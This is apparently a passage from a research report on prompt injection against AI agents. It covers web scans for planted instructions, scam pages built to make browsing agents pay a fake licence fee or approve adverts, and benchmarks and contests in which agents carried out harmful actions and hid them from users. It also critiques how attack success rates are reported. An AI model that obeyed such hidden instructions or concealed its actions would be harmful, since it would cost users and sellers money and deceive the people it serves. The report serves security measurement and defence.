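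Chen and colleagues argue that their results should transfer to real services because the replicas have the same screens and tools. But their main results include no comparison with the real services, and a replica with the same screens and tools can still lack what runs behind them, such as a spam filter or a bank's fraud checks. The replicas might also miss OpenClaw's group-chat flaw, because the flaw was in the part of OpenClaw that receives chats directly, while DTap delivers messages through a standard tool connection.

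Even GitInject uses simulation to prepare attacks. A live run takes one or two minutes, but the framework can also reconstruct the model's prompt on the tester's own computer and try an attack there in under five seconds. The tester then runs the promising attacks on GitHub. This is a sensible way to find working attacks, but it can't measure how many the simulation misses. To estimate that, the tester also needs to try a random sample of the simulated failures on GitHub. In Isbarov and colleagues' comparison, ten of the 57 attacks that AgentDojo scored as failures worked on GitHub.

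## Leaving out how often agents meet attacks: injections on the public web

GitInject, LivePI and almost every other test so far put an injection where the agent will read it, or at least where its task leads it. In ordinary use, most of the pages an agent reads contain no attack. Exposure is the first of the four factors that connect an injection to harm. A benchmark that sets it to 1 could overstate everyday risk by a factor of thousands.

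### Searching 1.2 billion pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) looked for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of known injections, searched every page for them and found 27,860 matches.

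More than half of the matches were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The team automatically accepted matches in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary purpose there. Two reviewers sorted the rest, often in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

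That is about one page in 124,000. An agent's chance of meeting an injection on its next page is different, because agents don't pick pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, although job boards and shops had higher rates even among popular sites. A few site owners also greatly affect the count. Five of the ten most common templates appeared on only one or two hosts each but together account for up to 3,368 pages.

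The true number of injections is certainly higher than the number found. The search could miss injections that use unfamiliar wording or other languages, appear inside pictures or on pages behind a login, or are shown only to AI agents.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in content that people had posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. These injections appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in 9 million. Yet WASP and many other benchmarks assume that attackers are commenters like these. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so it probably undercounts these attackers more than the others.

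### Saboteurs, pranksters and thieves

To study what injections are meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They had searched specifically for injections, so the extra cases can't help to estimate how common injections are.

The combined collection contains 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim. Of these, 8,469 are meant to fill the model's output with rubbish, such as random numbers. Requests that AI systems not reuse personal information or copyrighted text appear in 4,093, while 3,096 are meant to expose bots, for example on a sign-up form, and 1,521 promote a product, source or job candidate. Only 157 are meant to make the system run a harmful command, and 13 are meant to extract secrets.

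The team sorted these aims into offensive, defensive and underspecified, but did not count how many injections were malicious rather than jokes or tests. "Offensive" is a poor substitute for "malicious" because it includes the requests for rubbish. Many of those requests target scrapers, programs that copy a site's content, and a site owner who spoils a scraper's data isn't trying to steal from anyone. The aims closest to those in the benchmarks are promotion, harmful commands and theft of secrets, which account for at most 1,691 injections, or 11%. Some of those are probably jokes, while some of the 2,632 injections with no clear purpose may be malicious.

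In April 2026, Google published its own scan of several editions of Common Crawl. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious injections. The malicious ones were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could amount to a handful of pages.

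Security companies often classify similar pages as more serious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, grades an injection by the harm it would do if it worked, so it rates a one-line request to delete a database as critical. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a page's request for a poem about corn as a denial-of-service attack. Another of the ten has the label "AI funnies" in its code, which Sewani interprets as camouflage, though it seems at least as likely that somebody was joking.

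### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 different injections at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, making 5,200 runs, and the team checked each response by hand.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
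|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed injections more than three times as often in plain text as in HTML or snapshots. The team's explanation is that most of the injections are hidden from human readers, and the page's code contains clues to this, such as styling that makes text invisible. Plain text removes these clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

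The errors occurred because long pages exceeded what some models could read. A run that fails to produce a summary isn't evidence that the model resisted the injection. But errors can't account for most of the gap, since leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

Some models may never have received the injection. About half of the injections in the full collection were in HTTP headers, which appear only in the raw response, and a snapshot may omit hidden text. If the sample of 100 included such cases, some of the lower rates partly measure whether the model received the injection, and even the 3.9% rate understates how often models obey an injection they can read.

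Small open-weight models followed 8.0% of the plain-text injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The published figures imply that every successful injection against the medium-sized and closed models was in plain text. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These rates are similar to what Chen and colleagues found when they tried real-world injections on browser agents. Those injections worked at most 4% of the time before the attacker revised them. However, Khodayari and colleagues tested only page summarising, with models that had no tools. A model that follows an injected instruction to add random numbers to a summary might still refuse one to send money. An agent with a longer task could be more or less vulnerable.

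If an agent read archived pages at random, as plain text, and followed 3.9% of the injections it met, it would follow about one per 3.2 million pages. Most of the injections it followed would cause a nuisance rather than a theft. This estimate is much too rough to be a forecast, but it shows how much the risk depends on exposure, since even an agent that obeyed every injection would follow only one per 124,000 pages.

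### Criminal campaigns

The clearest evidence of criminal intent comes from pages that are already part of a scam. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 injections, mostly hidden, meant to trick an AI advert reviewer into approving it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform that tried to manipulate its detection systems in a similar way. These attacks targeted AI systems that screen content, which tests of shopping or email agents don't cover. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advert checker.

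In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns aimed at agents that browse for a user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the first, which used a website for a fake programming library. The page contained hidden instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and the operator had filled it with search terms to raise its ranking. The second campaign used a copy of a cryptocurrency site, with hidden instructions for models to recommend the copy as the genuine site.

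Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it on the first site with 26 models. Four of the models made the payment, though no real money was at risk. This demonstration on a criminal's page shows that the attack can work on some models, but not that it has worked on anyone's agent outside the test.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support this. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The site also offered human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

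The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some of them twice. Unit 42 and Sewani describe the same page asking for $5,000 through PayPal, and a running-shoe site in Unit 42's March report also appears in Zscaler's list of sites linked to the fake library.

Criminals are also selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found criminal forums advertising software that puts injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The adverts don't show that the tools work or that anyone has bought them, and Proofpoint doubts that agents would process the text in one of the PDFs. But three of the four products use channels that a scan of the public web can't cover.

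Researchers' demonstrations of attacks are much easier to find than victims. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. But the compromise of the coding tool Cline affected real users. A single planted GitHub issue could have been enough for that attack, so the number of injections on the web is a poor guide to the damage they can do.

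### One success rate, different victims

Suppose the headphone seller's planted review makes an agent buy the seller's pair instead of an equally good one at the same price. The shopper loses nothing, but a rival loses a sale and the shop's reviews become less trustworthy. An attack success rate counts this as one success, regardless of who bears the loss.

*Who Pays the Price?* measures these differences with StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop. Some attacks target the user, for example by getting the agent to reveal personal information or buy something unwanted. Others target the platform that runs the shop or the sellers on it, for instance with malicious cancellations. The researchers tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task. The table averages the published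 rates for the two agents.

| Who is harmed | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50.0% | 18.6% |
| Seller | 58.3% | 36.8% |
| Platform | 47.2% | 35.0% |

Attacks on users succeeded half the time but disrupted the user's task in less than a fifth of runs. Users, who have the most reason to complain, would therefore often see a completed task and no sign of trouble. Attacks on sellers succeeded somewhat more often and disrupted the task twice as often. Judging by the figures, though, each of these two groups had only six attack templates, so a different choice of templates could change the ranking.

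The platform row mostly covers the same runs as the other two rows. The researchers labelled every planted attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform, for example because the agent had taken an unauthorised action. Their conclusion that platforms are nearly always harmed too therefore largely follows from how they defined harm.

A shop deciding whether to allow agents, a seller worried about cancelled orders and a shopper with a saved credit card would each need a different part of these results. Losses vary even within one group. An unwanted purchase and a leaked address both count as successful attacks on the user, but the shopper can undo only the purchase, by returning it.

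StakeBench also shows that an agent's competence affects its exposure. With one agent, an attack meant to cause an unwanted purchase succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's homepage, and in 97.2% when it started at the injection. The second rate is about 1.4 times the first, the same ratio as the estimate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in RedTeamCUA.

### Why exposure could rise

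Low prevalence in 2025 is weak evidence about later years because attackers respond to what agents can do and how many people use them. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Proofpoint suspects most criminals haven't switched to attacking agents because deceiving people still works so well.

An example with mostly invented numbers shows how quickly the incentive could change. Suppose a scam page gets 10,000 visits a month, 0.1% of them from agents that can make payments, and 15% of those agents, roughly the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, pay $3 each. The scammer earns $4.50 a month from agents, which wouldn't cover a $150 subscription to an attack tool. If agents that can pay made up 20% of the visits, the same page would earn $900 without any improvement in the attack.

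Khodayari and colleagues looked at how long injections last. Of the pages with archived copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Many injections therefore persist, but this figure can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The team started from pages that had injections in October 2025 and looked backwards, so the sample excludes pages whose owners had already removed an injection.

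The lack of confirmed victims is also weak evidence, because web scans find attempts but don't show what happened to the agents that read them. Unit 42 acknowledges that defenders have limited visibility into which methods succeed. Users may not notice a successful attack either. In StakeBench, when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other, but disrupted the user's task in only 12.5% and 8.3%. A shopper who asked for headphones and received headphones has little reason to report an attack, and a developer might not question a $3 charge for a software licence.

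## Reporting one percentage: what an attack success rate stands for

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, that ranged from 0% to 85.7%. The tests differed in what the agent was doing, how strong the attacker was, how many tries it had and what Anthropic counted as a case. Someone who sees only one of these percentages can't tell how safe the model is.

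### Rates as estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. They compare it to the survival rate in a medical trial, which matters to doctors mainly for what it indicates about future patients. The probability behind an ASR depends on the success criteria, goals and attack conditions, and also on how the tester combines several tries at the same goal into one result.

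The paper sets two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the probability it is supposed to estimate.

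The main example of incoherence is comparing a one-shot rate with a best-of-k rate. The attacker gets one try at each goal under a one-shot rate, but k tries under a best-of-k rate, which counts a success if any of them works. RedTeamCUA counted this way with three tries. A jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation had a published ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based method. But GCG's rate was one-shot, while Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed. Any method that works on 1% of responses would succeed on about 98% of requests under that rule.

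Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In Chu and colleagues' earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best one scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the 88% is little evidence that a sophisticated method works much better than asking 50 times.

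A test can also lack validity. Chu and colleagues meant each of the 160 requests to break AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A high ASR on such requests may only show that the model answers reasonable questions.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can be wrong too. If the true success probability is α, the expected ASR is:

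expected ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes false positives and false negatives in different proportions on each. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one published jailbreak test, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it a higher one (64% against 36%).

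### From jailbreaks to agents

Most of this applies to agents, but their test cases have more parts. In a jailbreak, the harmful request is more or less the whole case. An agent case also includes the user's task, the available tools and the place where the attacker's text appears, so the tester has to specify a distribution of user tasks as well as attackers' goals. Sometimes the agent never opens the page with the injection, and the tester must decide whether to count the run as a failed attack or leave it out.

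Attackers also differ in how easily they can retry. A best-of-100 rate reasonably describes a patient person trying to jailbreak a chatbot, who can ask again and read each answer. For a seller who plants a review, the rate applies only if 100 agents read the review or the seller can practise on a copy of the agent.

The success of an attack is often easier to judge when the target is an agent, because a program can check many of the outcomes, while deciding whether text is harmful takes some judgement.

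### One try and a hundred tries

If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

An average ASR of 1% can also mean that attacks always succeed in 1% of cases and never succeed in the rest. An attacker with 100 tries would then still succeed in only 1% of cases, compared with 63% if every try had a 1% chance in every case. A tester who runs each case once can't distinguish these two situations. To tell them apart, the tester has to run each case many times and record how often the attack succeeds in each.

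A January 2025 evaluation by NIST's US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, showed the effect of repeated attempts. The team attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. Averaged over the five attacker goals described earlier, the success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The remaining 20% must be cases where attempts almost never succeed.

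New attacks had an even larger effect. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, the team wrote attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others it had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces. The 11% and 81% rates are both for one try against the same model, so a report that gave only the number of tries would omit the main reason they differ.

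Results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan show that the formula overestimates attack success by more as k grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. The overestimate arises because attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so later attempts are left with the harder ones.

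Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes, so a judge that is good enough for a one-shot test may be useless for a best-of-100 test. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attacks, and its errors are independent. After 100 tries per case, an agent that was never hijacked would appear to have been hijacked in 63% of cases.

### Two competitions with several headlines

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. Contestants succeeded against every agent, but only about one chat in 25 produced a violation. A journalist could accurately report that all the agents failed or that they resisted about 96% of attempts, depending on whether the journalist counted agents or chats. Neither figure measures indirect prompt injection alone, because the contest also included attacks by the user, such as persuading a medical assistant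 to reveal another patient's records.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor contest, which covered only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 contestants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Contestants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, so the success rate can correctly be reported as either 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

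Results for individual models also depend on the denominator. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet contestants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). If contestants had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 30. The successes were therefore concentrated in fewer scenarios, partly because contestants chose where to focus their effort.

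Each scenario used a fixed transcript in which the user had made a request and the agent had already fetched the attacker's text. The model under test wrote only what came next, sometimes using several tools. Contestants could read the transcript and knew exactly which harmful action they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. The rates don't cover attacks that build up over several turns, such as one in which a website helps the agent before asking for something harmful.

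Most scenarios also required the agent to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. This makes sense for an attacker who needs the user to stay unaware, but an agent that wires money to a thief has completed the harmful action even if it then tells the user.

Requiring concealment changes how the models compare. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives its ASR of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 carried it out in about 2% of attempts and concealed it in about a quarter of those. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when only concealed actions count, compared with about eight times when all harmful actions count. The rates for harmful actions may also be too low, because contestants may not have submitted attacks that the agent's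 answer revealed.

### What Anthropic's 1% counted

In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and made its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, available to more users. Anthropic wrote in a post that "a 1% attack success rate" still represented meaningful risk. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but the 1% figure does not necessarily mean that 100 attempts broke only 1% of the environments.

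The chart in the post gives an attack success rate of 1.4%. Its caption defines the rate as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered, so it excludes any injection the agent never saw. The 1.4% is for the model with its new safeguards, and the rate without them was 8.0%.

The share of environments that the attacker broke could be much higher than 1.4%. Each bar in the chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is about 31 to 45 successes. At 100 attempts per environment, 3,200 attempts would cover 32 environments. All the successes could have come from one environment, or nearly every environment could have had at least one. These possibilities would mean very different things to a user, and neither the post nor the model's system card, the safety document released with it, indicates which is closer to the truth.

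The Anthropic system card adds that another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the browser attacks and sometimes counted failures as successes. Such errors would inflate the reported attack success rate of 1.4%. If the judge miscounted just 1% of failed attacks, those errors could account for most of the reported successes.

Anthropic fixed much of this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It tested 389 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, replaced the language-model judge with a program, and reported attack success rates both by attempt and by scenario. The table below collects the results for Opus 4.5 from both cards, the post and the contest. The model was in its standard thinking mode in every row except the first and last.

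| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Tries per case | Success per try | Cases broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, November 2025, with safeguards | 100 | 1.4% | not given |
| Browser, February 2026, same safeguards | 10 | 0.21% | 1.03% |
| Browser, February 2026, no safeguards | 10 | 5.06% | 16.2% |
| Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Computer use, first attacker, no safeguards | 200 | 0.71% | 28.6% |
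| Computer use, stronger attacker, no safeguards | 200 | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Gray Swan contest | varied | 0.5% | 35.1% |

The 1.03% in the second row is a share of scenarios, so it doesn't confirm November's 1%, although the two numbers are close. The comparable figure is 0.21%, about a seventh of the original 1.4%. The lower figure doesn't show that the agent became safer, because Anthropic had also changed the scenarios, the judge and the number of attempts.

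### The same model against a stronger attacker

The two computer-use rows show how much a rate can depend on the attacker. The change was even larger with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before acting. In November, Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0% after 200 attempts in this mode. Anthropic then got a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, and in February the ASR for the same model in the same mode was 78.6%, so the earlier 0% evidently reflected the limits of the first attacker. Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude and that the agent could always find the injection, so it expects lower rates in ordinary use.

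VentureBeat treated two different attacks as one when it compared the results for Opus 4.6. It reported that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but "that same attack" succeeded 78.6% of the time in a graphical interface. Anthropic had introduced the stronger attacker for computer use. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an ASR of 0% in computer use too, so the comparison can't show that graphical interfaces are more dangerous than coding environments.

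The computer-use percentages are also less precise than they look. All the 200-attempt rates are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 attacker goals, and each goal changes the rate by about 7 percentage points. In the November card, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR after 200 attempts was higher with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but the difference is only one goal.

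Anthropic's later models have reached zero on its browser tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an ASR of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original browser test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without some of the usual safeguards. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%. A stronger attacker could also raise the measured rate again, as happened with Opus 4.5.

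### Rates from Anthropic, costs from OpenAI

OpenAI describes its progress differently, writing in a post about its browser, Atlas, that its cycle of finding and fixing attacks can make them "increasingly difficult and costly". It says it wants people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. In December 2025, it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

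A claim about the attacker's costs is in some ways more useful than an ASR, because attackers give up when an attack costs more than it earns. But it should also include numbers, such as the hours or attempts a skilled attacker needs to break each new version. The goal of trusting an agent like a colleague is harder to check, because people differ in how much they trust their colleagues.

The two companies' statements also cover different parts of the risk. OpenAI's remark in November 2025 that attackers had not yet significantly adopted prompt injection was about exposure. Anthropic's browser rates exclude exposure by design, because they count only injections the agent encountered. Forecasting losses would require both kinds of information about the same product, and combining OpenAI's observation with Anthropic's rate would describe neither company's agent.

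### A rate, a curve or a case

A single rate is easy to compare and remember, which is probably why companies and journalists like it. NIST argues that results over several attempts can be more realistic where attackers can easily try again. A curve showing the attack success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts lets readers choose the point that fits their situation. Someone worried about a single phishing email can look at the rate for one attempt, while a company whose agent reads thousands of messages from strangers should look at the rates for many attempts.

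A curve has problems too. Its far end depends heavily on the attacker's skill, as the computer-use results show, and sometimes on very few goals. A curve can also mix the effect of repeating an attack with the effect of improving it, as in the BrowseSafe++ results.

Instead of a percentage, researchers can publish reproducible cases, as security researchers do when they disclose flaws in GitHub workflows. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the average success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but criticize people who use the results to make comparisons. With a reproducible case, a developer can fix the weakness and check the fix, which is hard to do with a percentage.

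On Gray Swan's benchmark, indirect attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 21.7% of the time after 100 attempts with extended thinking, and 14.8% without it. Earlier Claude models had lower rates with extended thinking. Anthropic couldn't find out why the pattern reversed, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private. Anthropic and Gray Swan had also found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark, so some rates in earlier system cards no longer matched the new ones.

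Researchers have reason to keep attacks private, because published attacks can help criminals and future models may train on them. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released their test software and 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model. They shared other attacks with the affected companies and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. This lets some people check the results without giving everyone a working attack on a popular product.

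For measurement, the record of successes and failures for each case is the most useful thing to publish, even if the attack text stays private. Readers can use that record to calculate a single rate or a curve, and they can't reconstruct it if only a single rate is published. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct an unfair comparison because the original researchers hadn't kept detailed enough data.

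### Counting near-identical attacks

Contestants copy what works, so a contest's ASR also depends on what counts as a separate attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates (the same text used on the same model in the same scenario), so an attack with one character changed counted as new.

Many of the successful attacks were near-copies of each other. One group of 63 very similar attacks, all from one contestant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It is reasonable to count all 63, because each beat a particular model in a particular scenario, and criminals also reuse templates that work. But someone who wants to know how many different weaknesses the contest found should probably count the group once.

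Near-copies of an attack can push the ASR in either direction. It rises when a contestant submits 50 slight variations of a working template and falls when someone tries 500 variations of an idea that never works. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some people's repeated use of one strategy biases their comparison of strategies. They left the repeats in the data because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them.

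Removing exact duplicates also discards information about how reliable an attack is. If a contestant sends the same attack to the same model ten times and it works twice, a researcher needs all ten tries to estimate its reliability. The one record left after removing duplicates could show either a success or a failure. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the models where they had first worked, many failed. It would be better to keep every try and label the copies, so that readers can count attempts, distinct attacks or scenarios.

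### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report states:

- **The agent:** the model and its thinking mode, the software around it, and which safeguards were on.
- **The cases:** the user tasks and attacker goals, how many there were, and whether the testers chose them because earlier attacks had worked.
- **The attacker:** what it knew and controlled, what feedback it received, and whether anyone had designed its attacks for this agent.
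- **Success:** whether the agent had to start the attacker's task, finish it or also hide it, and how often the judge made each kind of mistake.
- **The denominator:** attempts, injections encountered or scenarios, and what happened to runs in which the agent crashed or never met the injection.
- **The tries:** how many each case received, whether the attack changed between them, and how many succeeded in each case.
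- **Copies:** which attacks the testers treated as duplicates, and whether they removed them.

Anthropic's November figure came with several of these details, including the number of attempts per environment and the exclusion of unseen injections. It came without the number of environments and the share that the attacker broke at least once, which a reader would need to tell a few serious weaknesses from a small risk everywhere.
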